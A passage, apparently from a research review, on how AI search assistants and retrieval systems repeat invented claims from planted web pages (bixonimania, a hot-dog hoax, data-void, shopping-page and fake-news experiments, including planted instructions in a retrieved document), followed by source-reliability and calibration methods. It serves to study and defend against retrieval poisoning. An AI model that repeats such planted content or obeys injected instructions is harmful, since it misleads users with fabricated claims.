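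Some researchers believed the preprints too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and cited the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the chatbots more confident. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the paper. The paper also didn't corroborate the claim, because it took the claim from the preprint.

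The journal *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Bixonimania* was online for nearly two years before the preprint server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

The invented name works as a partial control, because a chatbot is very unlikely to have produced it without the team's pages. But neither magazine reports how many questions the team asked or what share of the answers were wrong. The team also had no comparison page about a real but equally obscure condition, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have passed, as it would in the SMeL Test's lone-source task.

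Several assistants began giving corrected answers after the *Nature* report. Repeating the test now would show little about how they treat unreviewed claims, because many web pages, including a Wikipedia article, describe bixonimania as fake.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It credited him with winning a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Germain says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the whole thing took 20 minutes. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

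One trial can't show why Claude did better. It may have doubted the page, failed to find it, or been reluctant to repeat any boast from a personal website. Germain could have distinguished these explanations by also publishing a true page about an equally obscure contest. An assistant with good judgement might have mentioned both pages and said that the only source for each claim was the winner's own site.

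The publicity soon changed what the assistants could find. On 25 February a reader of *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) posted an answer from Grok that called Germain's article "deliberately fake". The answer also described how other assistants had repeated the article's claims as fact, so Grok was evidently drawing on coverage published after the hoax was exposed. Its answer is no evidence that it would have questioned the page a week or two earlier.

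Germain's subject was easy to dominate. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for it showed a flat line. Researchers use the term "data void" for a search topic with little or no reliable material.

### Fifty-six data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of stunt experimentally in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page for each. One page described a hair tool that could supposedly cure headaches. The researchers kept the claims harmless and took the pages down afterwards.

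Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim. They asked each question in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which produced 504 answers. They counted a page as surfaced if the answer cited it, used its content without a link, or only listed its address among the sources.

The pages appeared in 156 answers (31.0 percent), and 144 of those answers cited the page. The result depended heavily on the website. Twenty pages were on an established site, 21 were on new sites that Google had indexed, and 15 were on new sites that search engines had to find on their own.

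| Assistant | Established site | New site, indexed | New site, left to be discovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column probably mean that the assistants' searches never found those pages, so they are weak evidence about the assistants' judgement. Excluding them raises the overall rate from 31 to 42.3 percent. The 31 percent figure depends on how many hard-to-find pages the researchers chose to publish, so it doesn't estimate the success rate of false pages on the web. It also applies only to people who ask about the invented claim itself. Someone who asked a general question about headaches would be much less likely to encounter the hair tool.

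The 42.3 percent is an average over answers, so it understates how many pages got through. Of the 41 pages on the first two kinds of site, 33 surfaced in at least one of their nine answers. A page that presented green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding surfaced in all nine. A page about governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside surfaced in none, even though it was on the established site. Claims tied to recent events surfaced most often, and conspiracy theories least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make assistants more cautious, but they couldn't test this.

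They found no evidence that the choice of assistant made a substantial difference, and the assistants' averages were all between 30 and 33 percent. But the table shows that the assistants differed greatly in how they responded to the website, which the statistical analysis didn't test. Gemini surfaced pages on the established site more than five times as often as pages on new, indexed sites, while ChatGPT surfaced both about equally often. All three assistants answered questions about the same pages, so differences between the claims can't explain this.

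Nobody outside the research team had checked any of these pages, so Gemini's higher rate for the established site reflects the site's age, links or search ranking rather than scrutiny of the claim. The experiment can't show whether the preference came from the language model or from the search engine that supplied the pages.

### Warnings, and the missing comparison

An AI search answer can use a page and still warn the user to doubt it. Guerra and colleagues looked for warnings, such as a note that a claim was unverified, in the 149 answers that cited or used a page's content. Only 40 of them (26.8 percent) had one. The other 109, or 22 percent of all the answers in the experiment, repeated an invented claim with no warning.

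Sceptical questions made only a small difference to whether a page surfaced, and that difference could have been due to chance. But warnings accompanied 41 percent of the invented content in answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16 percent in answers to neutral ones. Overall, the assistants repeated an invented claim without a warning in 15 percent of answers to sceptical questions and 25 percent of answers to neutral ones.

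People who have just heard a rumour are likely to repeat its wording when they look it up. When the researchers added phrases from the false pages to the neutral questions, the pages appeared in 38 to 39 percent of answers, up from 29 to 32 percent.

Before publishing the pages, two of the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 claims, which is the nearest thing to a control. ChatGPT denied 17 of them and related the other six to real concepts, adding unsupported claims in three cases. So it usually rejected the claims before the pages existed, and a single page was often enough to change its answer. The researchers also report a success rate of zero for this check, but that was guaranteed because there were no pages to cite yet. They didn't run the check on Gemini or Sonar Pro.

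The experiment included no accurate pages, so the 42.3 percent rate at which the assistants surfaced false pages doesn't show whether they can tell false pages from true ones. The researchers could have tested this by also publishing 41 true pages about obscure subjects, each the only source for its claim. If the assistants had surfaced the true pages 90 percent of the time, the difference would indicate some ability to tell them apart, while a rate of about 42 percent would indicate none.

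The low rate of warnings is easier to interpret. A note that only one page supports a claim is appropriate whether or not the page is accurate, and three-quarters of the answers that needed such a note had no warning of any kind. These results apply to the versions tested, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### One altered page among ten

The pages in that experiment had almost no competition. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) studied shopping questions, for which a search usually returns plenty of genuine pages. For each of 225 products, they saved ten real search results, mostly in Chinese. They replaced the main brand in some of these pages with an invented one and asked models for recommendations. Because they altered saved copies, no shopper saw the fake brands, and the test covers only what a model does after a search returns such a page.

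When only the top result of ten had been altered, six open-weight models recommended the invented brand for 2 to 27 percent of products, depending on the model. When the altered page was in any lower position, the share averaged 1 to 4 percent.

The top result was also the most open to abuse. At least 52 percent of top results came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can post, compared with about 19 percent of results in fourth to tenth place.

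Altering the top three results was much more effective. Twelve models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then recommended the invented brand for 13 to 74 percent of the products. This study did have controls, and they clearly show that the altered pages were responsible. The models never named an invented brand in 275 answers when given the original pages, and did so in 5 of 1,680 answers when given no pages.

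With three altered pages, the models recommended the invented brand for 82 percent of dining questions on average, but for only 23 percent of questions about phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute the difference to how familiar the models were with the real brands. A model that has learned about the main phone makers has reason to doubt an unfamiliar one, but it can't treat every unfamiliar restaurant as fake, since most real restaurants are unfamiliar to it too.

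In the two models that Luo and Chen tested both ways, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of fake recommendations by 9 and 18 percentage points. Answers that recommended a fake brand also often cited popular support, such as "community discussion" that appeared in none of the altered pages. The model had made up this support, but it would look like corroboration to the user.

### One false news article

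Some AI systems search the news to predict events, such as whether a share price will rise or who will win an election. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether one invented article could change these forecasts. The study used 183 questions about stocks and 308 from forecasting sites and prediction markets. For each question, the researchers wrote a false article that favoured one outcome.

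Zhang and Stadie first made sure that a simple system, which searches once and makes one forecast, read the false article. On stock questions, 74 to 82 percent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side, depending on the model. A genuine news article in its place changed the forecast a third as often. They conclude that the invented content, rather than the presence of an extra document, caused the effect. But the false articles were written to favour one side, while the genuine ones were chosen only for being recent and may have had little bearing on the question, so the comparison doesn't show that models trust false news more than equally dramatic true news.

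They then added the articles to an archive of real news and let each system run its own searches. Besides the simple system, they tested rebuilt versions of two leading forecasters, AIA Forecaster and a system from Grok's developer, xAI. Both run many searches and combine several forecasts. The table shows how often each system found the false article and what share of opposing forecasts changed to agree with it.

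| Questions about | Simple system | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic figures | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

More thorough searching made the systems more likely to find the false article. Finding evidence against it could have protected them, but nobody publishes denials of events that only one obscure article has reported. On political questions, the two advanced systems switched sides at least twice as often as the simple one.

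The stock figures warrant more caution. The simple system found the false article in only 17 percent of runs, yet 33 percent of its opposing forecasts switched. Many of those switches probably came from ordinary variation between runs, and some of the advanced systems' switches may have too. Each archive also held only a few thousand passages, so a false article would probably be harder to find on the open web.

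The models could not reliably tell the false articles from genuine news. When asked whether passages were fabricated, they flagged the invented ones but also nearly half of the genuine news. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, the models often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but still gave a confident forecast. As in the laboratory tests, a model could detect a problem with the evidence without taking it into account. Reversing the order of the articles could reverse the forecast.

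A user might never notice the damage, because the systems' average accuracy hardly changed. The forecasts became more accurate when the false article happened to favour the right outcome and less accurate when it didn't.

### Kremlin-linked sites and Grokipedia

These experiments bear on a dispute about why chatbots sometimes cite websites linked to the Kremlin. One explanation is that the sites' operators publish so many pages that AI systems absorb them. Guerra and colleagues report that Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of several popular chatbots and attributed the citations to data voids instead.

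If flooding is the cause, chatbots should cite these sites even on well-covered subjects, and more often as the number of pages grows. If data voids are the cause, chatbots should cite these sites mostly on questions that reliable outlets have ignored, and less often once those outlets publish something. The bixonimania and hot dog cases fit the data-void explanation, because assistants corrected their answers after reliable coverage appeared.

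The 56 invented claims also support the data-void explanation, since one page each was often enough. Volume can matter too, since three altered pages were far more effective than one in Luo and Chen's study. Flooding can also exploit data voids, because a network that publishes about thousands of minor subjects will be the only source on some of them. The study of Kremlin-linked sites was observational, so it couldn't separate the effects of volume and data voids as cleanly as an experiment that varied both the number of false pages and the amount of reliable coverage.

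Removing duplicate propaganda would help against flooding, but it would do little when the only page on a question is false. In that case, somebody needs to publish a reliable answer, or the assistant needs to be able to report that it hasn't found one.

AI-written encyclopedias could fill data voids on a much larger scale, without any intent to deceive. Assistants have cited Grokipedia, an xAI encyclopedia written by AI rather than volunteers. Such a site can cover any number of subjects that no person has written about. Its article on the hamlet would add no corroboration if the AI had copied the population from Wikipedia, and if the AI had guessed, the article would publish a made-up number in the format of a reference work.

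None of the three experiments covered Grokipedia, so they can't show how often its errors end up in assistants' answers. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of its claims about obscure subjects, check them against primary sources, and ask assistants about both the true and the false ones. Including the true claims would provide a comparison with accurate pages, which the tests on live search have lacked.

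## Retrieval systems that weight sources by reliability

Developers can weigh sources in the retrieval system instead of leaving this to the language model. The system estimates how reliable each source is and uses the estimates to choose which documents the model reads or how much each source's answer counts. Waiting for better models may not be enough. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Instructing the models to assess the source first helped.

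### Estimating answers and reliability together

Nobody has measured the reliability of most sources, so the system has to infer it from their claims. Methods that do this are called truth discovery. They assume that a source is reliable if most of its claims are true, and that a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the system starts with a guess, such as equal reliability for every source. It works out the most likely answers from that guess, re-estimates each source's reliability from those answers, and repeats until the results settle. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an early version that estimated how often individual doctors made mistakes when nobody knew the patients' true condition.

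*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the principle with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
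| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time. A majority vote gets Obama's birthplace wrong, because two of the three sources say Kenya, and it can't settle Gandhi's at all. According to Li and colleagues, truth discovery gets all six right, because it learns to trust Source 2 and can then side with a minority of one. (Whether it would really learn this from six politicians is doubtful, as the arithmetic below shows.)

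### Using shared mistakes to find copies

Copying can defeat this procedure. If many sites repeat one site's errors, the errors win the first vote, and the system then rates those sites as reliable because they agreed with the winning answers. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes a way to detect copying by checking whether two sources share mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because there is only one right answer, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

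Their formulas show that a shared wrong answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right one. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, and each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same right answer 64 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 0.04 percent of the time. If one copies 80 percent of its answers from the other, those figures rise to 77 and 16 percent. One shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while one shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400.

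The system starts with no information about which answers are wrong, so it estimates copying, reliability and the correct answers together. It has to account for copying from the first round. Otherwise it would treat a widely copied error as true, and wouldn't count sharing that error as evidence of copying.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested reliability weighting on listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A simple vote among the shops found the right authors for 71 percent of these books. Allowing for each shop's accuracy raised this to 79 percent, allowing for copying between shops raised it more, to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. A vote among just the ten most-copied shops was right for only 58 percent.

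The method needs sources that overlap, and of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, fewer than 3,000 had at least ten books in common. Li and colleagues point out that it also has trouble when a source copies from an accurate one, because the two then share few mistakes. If a second website had copied the hamlet's population correctly from Wikipedia, the two pages would share one true value, which is almost no evidence of copying, so the system would count the copy as corroboration.

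### Scoring the web by its facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. A fact here is a simple statement such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The software misread pages more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately. Otherwise an accurate site could get a bad score because the software had misread it.

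The system needed at least five facts to score a page on its own, and 74 percent of the pages in the collection yielded fewer. It pooled each of those with pages from the same site that stated the same kind of fact, such as dates of birth, and if that still wasn't enough, with the whole site. This is similar to shrinkage, but with a sharp cutoff, since a page with four facts gets the group's score and a page with five gets its own. The hamlet's article would probably get Wikipedia's score for populations, which is at least more specific than Wikipedia's overall score.

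The trust scores had almost no relation to a site's prominence, as measured by PageRank. The researchers examined 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Trust scores can therefore help find accurate sites that few others link to.

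But each of these 100 sites had a long record, having supplied hundreds of facts or more. The wider evaluation also left out obscure subjects, because it marked a fact as true or false mainly by looking it up in Freebase, a public database that could settle only 26 percent of the facts. The hamlet's population would probably have been among the rest.

### How RA-RAG works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024; presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025) introduced RA-RAG, a system that applies truth discovery to language models. RA-RAG searches each source separately, whereas ordinary retrieval mixes documents from all sources. The model answers from each source alone, or replies "I don't know" if that source has nothing relevant. Other programs then discard answers that the documents don't support and group answers that mean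 the same thing.

Before anyone uses the system, it estimates each source's reliability on a set of practice questions:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose sources have the largest total weight.
3. For each source, calculate w, the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Change the source's weight to v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

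The formula uses N because N sources can give at most N different answers. A source that picked one of N answers at random would be right 1/N of the time, so the formula gives it a weight of zero.

Suppose one source with a w of 0.9 gives the hamlet's population as 27, and two sources with a w of 0.5 give it as 72. The first source has a weight of 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and the other two have 0.5 each, so 27 wins by 1.7 to 1.0. If somebody adds another copy of the page that gives 72, with the same w, N rises to 4. The first source then has a weight of 2.6 and the other three have 1.0 each, so the wrong answer wins by 3.0 to 2.6.

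Even sources that have nothing to do with the question can change the result, because they increase N. As N grows, a source with a w of 0.9 gets closer to counting only 1.8 times as much as one with a w of 0.5. In a database of more than ten sources, two sources at 0.5 therefore outvote one at 0.9, even if all the others return "I don't know". Hwang and colleagues say that N can be limited to a manageable size, which would reduce this problem.

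Whether 27 should win over 72 depends on whether the original two weak sources are independent. With 100 equally likely wrong numbers, as in the earlier example, 72 would be 91 percent likely to be right if they were independent. If one had copied the other, 27 would be 82 percent likely to be right. RA-RAG gives the same answer in both cases because its formula doesn't account for independence.

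The procedure can be fragile when there is little data, as the six politicians show. In the first round, Sources 2 and 3 each match the majority on four of the five politicians for whom a majority exists. The outcome then depends on how the system happens to break the tie over Gandhi's birthplace. If it picks Porbandar, Source 2 scores higher than Source 3, and after a few rounds the system accepts all of Source 2's answers. If it picks Mumbai, it ends up accepting all of Source 3's answers, including that Washington was born in Maryland and Obama in Kenya.

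### Sources with one scored answer

The formula also treats a short record the same as a long one. If a source has answered only one practice question, its w is either 0 or 1, which gives it a weight of −1 or 3 when there are four sources. A blog that got its only question right would therefore outrank a reference site that was right 90 times out of 100, which would have a weight of 2.6. If the blog got that question wrong, it would count against any answer it supported.

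Shrinkage would correct this. With the same starting assumption as before (an imaginary record of six right answers and four wrong ones), the calculation gives:

| Record | w | Weight | w after shrinkage | Weight after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 right out of 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| 0 right out of 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 2.49 |

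(Weights are for N = 4.)

*Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) notes that many web sources make only a few claims about one or two subjects, and that misjudging the reliability of these sources makes fact verification worse. One method in Li and colleagues' survey addresses this by calculating a confidence interval for each source's reliability.

RA-RAG has a further problem with subjects that only one source covers. If only one source answers a question, RA-RAG chooses that answer, so it counts as a match whether or not it's true. A site could earn a perfect score by writing only about places that no other site mentions. An obvious remedy is to leave such questions out of the calculation. Li and colleagues report that one truth discovery method worked better after its developers removed every question on which all the sources agreed. But if single-source questions were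 left out, a source that covered only unique subjects would have no score.

### The RA-RAG benchmark

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mostly on simulated sources. They took 1,600 questions from each of three standard question sets, using 200 to estimate reliability and 1,400 for testing. For each question, GPT-4o-mini generated nine paraphrases of a correct Wikipedia passage and nine wrong answers, with three documents for each wrong answer. Every simulated source had documents on about 60 percent of the questions, and each source's reliability determined how often those documents were correct.

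The harshest version had nine sources, each right either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with Llama 3 8B as the language model.

| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | 46% | 29% |
| Majority vote | 74% | 63% | 33% |
| RA-RAG | 74% | 70% | 56% |
| Weighted vote with known reliabilities | 75% | 70% | 56% |

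RA-RAG did nearly as well as a system that was given each source's true reliability. But with only one bad source, a plain majority vote did as well as RA-RAG, so most of the benefit of weighting comes when bad sources are common.

RA-RAG could identify the two good sources, even though the other seven were nearly always wrong, because the bad sources disagreed with one another. Each picked one of the nine wrong answers at random, so a typical question had about 1.5 votes for the right answer and only 0.4 for any particular wrong one. If the seven had copied from one another, their shared wrong answer would have had about 3.8 votes. The first round would usually have chosen it, and RA-RAG would have given more weight to the wrong sources. The benchmark generated every source independently, so it did not test what happens when sources copy one another.

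The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources: two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google News, and had GPT-4o-mini answer it using the results.

| Source | Share of claims true | RA-RAG's estimate | Claims it judged correctly | Correct if every claim got the more common verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
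| Politician A | 17% | 18% | 95% | 84% |
| Politician B | 61% | 54% | 93% | 61% |
| X account | 74% | 66% | 80% | 74% |

The estimates are good, but the third result is less impressive because, as the last column shows, someone who believed every post from the X account would have been right nearly as often as the system. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a lack of other sources on very recent news. For the politicians, the truth labels came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the searches may well have found PolitiFact's own articles. If so, the system only had to find the verdict of someone who had already checked the claim. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with. They didn't test whether weighting real sources this way improved a model's answers.

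### Multiplying relevance by reliability

A much simpler design assigns each type of source a fixed score. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) chose these scores by hand and multiplied each document's relevance to the question by the score for its source type. Peer-reviewed work got 0.95, government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated pages 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated pages 0.30.

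The reranking method was tested on ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32 to 28 percent, so most of the improvement came from removing harmless but irrelevant documents. For two of the ten questions, reranking increased the number of misleading documents in the top five.

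This was also an easy test, because all the misleading documents were accurately labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Misleading documents were harder to suppress when their labels overstated their reliability.

The scores penalize low-rated sources heavily. A page from an unknown source would score only 0.35 even if it matched the question perfectly, and a journal article could outrank it with a relevance of 0.37. If the hamlet's article counted as user-generated, it could score at most 0.40, so a government report on the province with a relevance of 0.45 would rank above it even without containing the answer. Reliability can't make up for irrelevance, because a reliable document about something else can't answer the question.

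Hand-picked scores also aren't necessarily the best available. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that its own method of scoring credibility outperformed hand-crafted rules by 7.1 percent.

### Learning from feedback

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users report whether an answer was right. The system then raises or lowers the score of each contributing source according to how much its documents influenced the answer. It records the scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can alter. The feedback can still be wrong, because a user who asks about the hamlet's population usually doesn't know whether the answer was right.

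The system ranks documents by

(1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

where α is between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues simulated six sources, whose documents ranged from fully intact to fully corrupted. When all six had versions of the same documents, feedback raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 31 to 43 percent, close to the 44 percent it reached with clean data. When each source had different documents, accuracy rose only from 29 to 31 percent. The researchers explain that the system sometimes promoted irrelevant documents because they came from a reliable source. Setting α to 1, so that relevance no longer counted in the final ranking, reduced accuracy in the first setting to about 34 percent.

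The feedback score is a running total, not a success rate, so it favours established sources. If each right answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, a source that was right 600 times out of 1,000 would gain 200 points, while a new source that was right ten times out of ten would gain 10. RA-RAG has the opposite problem, since it would rank the new source first based on only ten answers. Shrinkage would also rank the new source first, at 80 percent against 60, but with a weight that reflected its short record.

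### Finding a consistent set of documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieved documents with one another instead of estimating each source's record. A language model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and writes the final answer from that group. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents ranked higher in the search.

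For example, suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, and so are 1, 2 and 5, but no larger group is. The system uses 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers proved that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance that the chosen group includes any of the attacker's documents shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half.

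In one test, Shen and colleagues planted instructions in one of ten retrieved documents that told the model to give a particular wrong answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, ordinary RAG fell from 67 percent accuracy to 31 percent when the altered document was ranked first. Their system, which filters the documents, fell from 66 to 60 percent. When the altered document was ranked tenth, their system was right 65 percent of the time. Without an attack, its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of ordinary RAG.

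The guarantee assumes that the honest documents agree with one another and outnumber the false ones. Neither assumption holds in a data void. If the only page about an invented disease is the hoax, nothing contradicts it, and the system keeps it. In the experiments, the system discarded documents from which the model answered "I don't know", so irrelevant pages wouldn't count against the hoax. Old errors can also form a majority. If three pages have copied the wrong population for the hamlet and one gives the census figure, the three wrong pages form the largest consistent group.

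Shen and colleagues use search rank as a sign of reliability because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate it. A high rank is therefore hard to get for many queries, but it doesn't mean somebody has checked the page. Luo and Chen found in their shopping searches that top results often come from sites where anyone can post.

### When a source has no record

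A new site has no past claims to score, so a system has to rely on other signals. These are all at least weak evidence about scrutiny or care, but they can be abused.

| Signal | Why it might help | How someone could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of similar pages or of the whole site | Pages from one site often go through the same process | Publish on a site with a good average, or add many easy facts |
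| Type of publisher | Journals and official bodies usually review what they publish | Give the page a false label |
| Links and search rank | Prominent pages have more readers who might object | Buy links or optimise the page for search engines |
| Edit history | Later editors may have checked the claims | Make trivial edits from several accounts |
| Agreement with other pages | Independent sources rarely make the same mistake | Publish reworded copies |
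| Citation of a primary source | Others can check the claim against it | Cite a real document that doesn't support the claim |

A site could realistically build a high score from easy facts and then publish a false claim about something that matters. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues examined 100 high-scoring sites and rejected 12 because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statements that its films were in Hindi.

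The citation is the most useful signal on the list, because the system can open the cited document and compare it with the claim. For the hamlet, the system would check the claim against the census instead of guessing how much scrutiny the web page had received. This takes more work than reading a label, but a forger would have to falsify the census as well as the page.

A developer can also check a small sample of claims by hand and use the results to set the starting estimates. According to Li and colleagues, even a small set of known answers can improve truth discovery. In the *Knowledge-Based Trust* experiments, starting from known facts instead of a default reliability of 80 percent cut the average squared error in judging facts from 0.105 to 0.054. The lower figure may be too optimistic, because Freebase supplied facts for both the starting estimates and the evaluation. When the system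 started from the default, pooling small sources reduced the error to 0.090. When it started from known facts, pooling made the results slightly worse, which suggests that evidence about the page itself was better than an average for its neighbours.

### The cost of discounting too much

All these methods could rank good sources too low if they are new, local or specialist. A hydrologist's new blog about one river has few links, no feedback and no other site to agree with it. If the system ranks the blog low, nobody reads it, so it never builds a record. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's experiment with updating source scores, blogs, user-generated pages, AI-generated pages and unknown sources never reached the top five results, so their scores never changed.

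Measuring accuracy can help small, obscure sites that state many checkable facts. Most of the 85 trustworthy sites in Google's sample had low PageRanks, so a search engine that used the trust scores would have shown them more often. But this doesn't help the hydrologist, whose blog contains claims that no other source can confirm.

Another reply is that a low weight does no harm unless sources disagree. If only one source answers a question, a weighted vote selects that answer whatever the source's weight. RA-RAG mostly preserves this advantage, because it consults sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, so it would eventually reach the hamlet's article. A system that multiplies relevance by reliability might drop the article before it reached the model. To protect obscure sources, a developer should therefore apply the discount when sources conflict, and be much more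 cautious about using it to decide which sources the model receives.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with and without this precaution, using 1,000 simulated sources. It was right 76.8 percent of the time when it used the four most reliable sources that had an answer, and 68.9 percent when it used the four most reliable sources regardless of whether they had one. Consulting all 1,000 sources gave 78.0 percent, but required 1,000 calls to the language model per question instead of about nine.

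A system could also reserve some places for sources it knows little about. Lu and colleagues' system chooses sources at random, with better odds for those that have been useful before. Its accuracy improved as it consulted more sources per question, up to five of the six. Some unfamiliar sources will be bad, but a system that learns from feedback can discover the good ones only by trying them.

Some services go to the other extreme and read only an approved collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes how such a service can trust its sources but can't cover every question. That may be worth it for medical advice, but a general chatbot with the same restriction couldn't answer questions about most hamlets.

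The measured losses probably understate the problem, because they come mostly from simulated sources. In the RA-RAG benchmark, each source answered about 120 of the 200 practice questions, so none had a short record. All the sources covered the same range of subjects, and none copied another. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) examined real data in two subject areas where its researchers had expected the data to be clean, and found many low-quality sources and a lot of inconsistency. The best methods of the time only partly resolved the inconsistency.

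None of these evaluations counted how many correct answers a system lost because it distrusted an obscure but accurate page. The closest measurement comes from Metales and colleagues' news simulation, where requiring two independent reports meant rejecting half the true claims.

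## Calibrated hedging: passing the discount on to the reader

A model can discount a claim correctly and still mislead readers if its answer states everything with the same confidence. The model has to put the discount into words, and readers have to notice those words and respond sensibly.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence are true. But users of a calibrated model may still be unable to tell which claims to worry about. Suppose a chatbot makes 200 claims. Half come from well-checked sources, and 95 percent of those are true. The other half each come from a single page, and 70 percent of those are true. If the chatbot gave every claim a confidence of 82.5 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 165 of the 200 are true.

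Those confidences lack sharpness, meaning that they do little to separate likely claims from unlikely ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each claim and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

| Stated confidence | Well-checked claims | Single-source claims | All 200 claims |
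| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% for everything | 0.048 | 0.273 | 0.160 |
| 70% for everything | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| 82.5% for everything | 0.063 | 0.226 | 0.144 |
| 95% and 70% separately | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.129 |

In this example, believing every claim too much is as bad as discounting every claim too much. Separate confidences work best, and they also lead to better decisions. If a reader gains one point by acting on a true claim and loses three by acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile when the claim is more than 75 percent likely to be true. A reader who sees 82.5 percent confidence for every claim acts on all 200 and gains 165 − 105 = 60 points. A reader who sees separate confidences acts only on the well-checked claims and gains 95 − 15 = 80 points.

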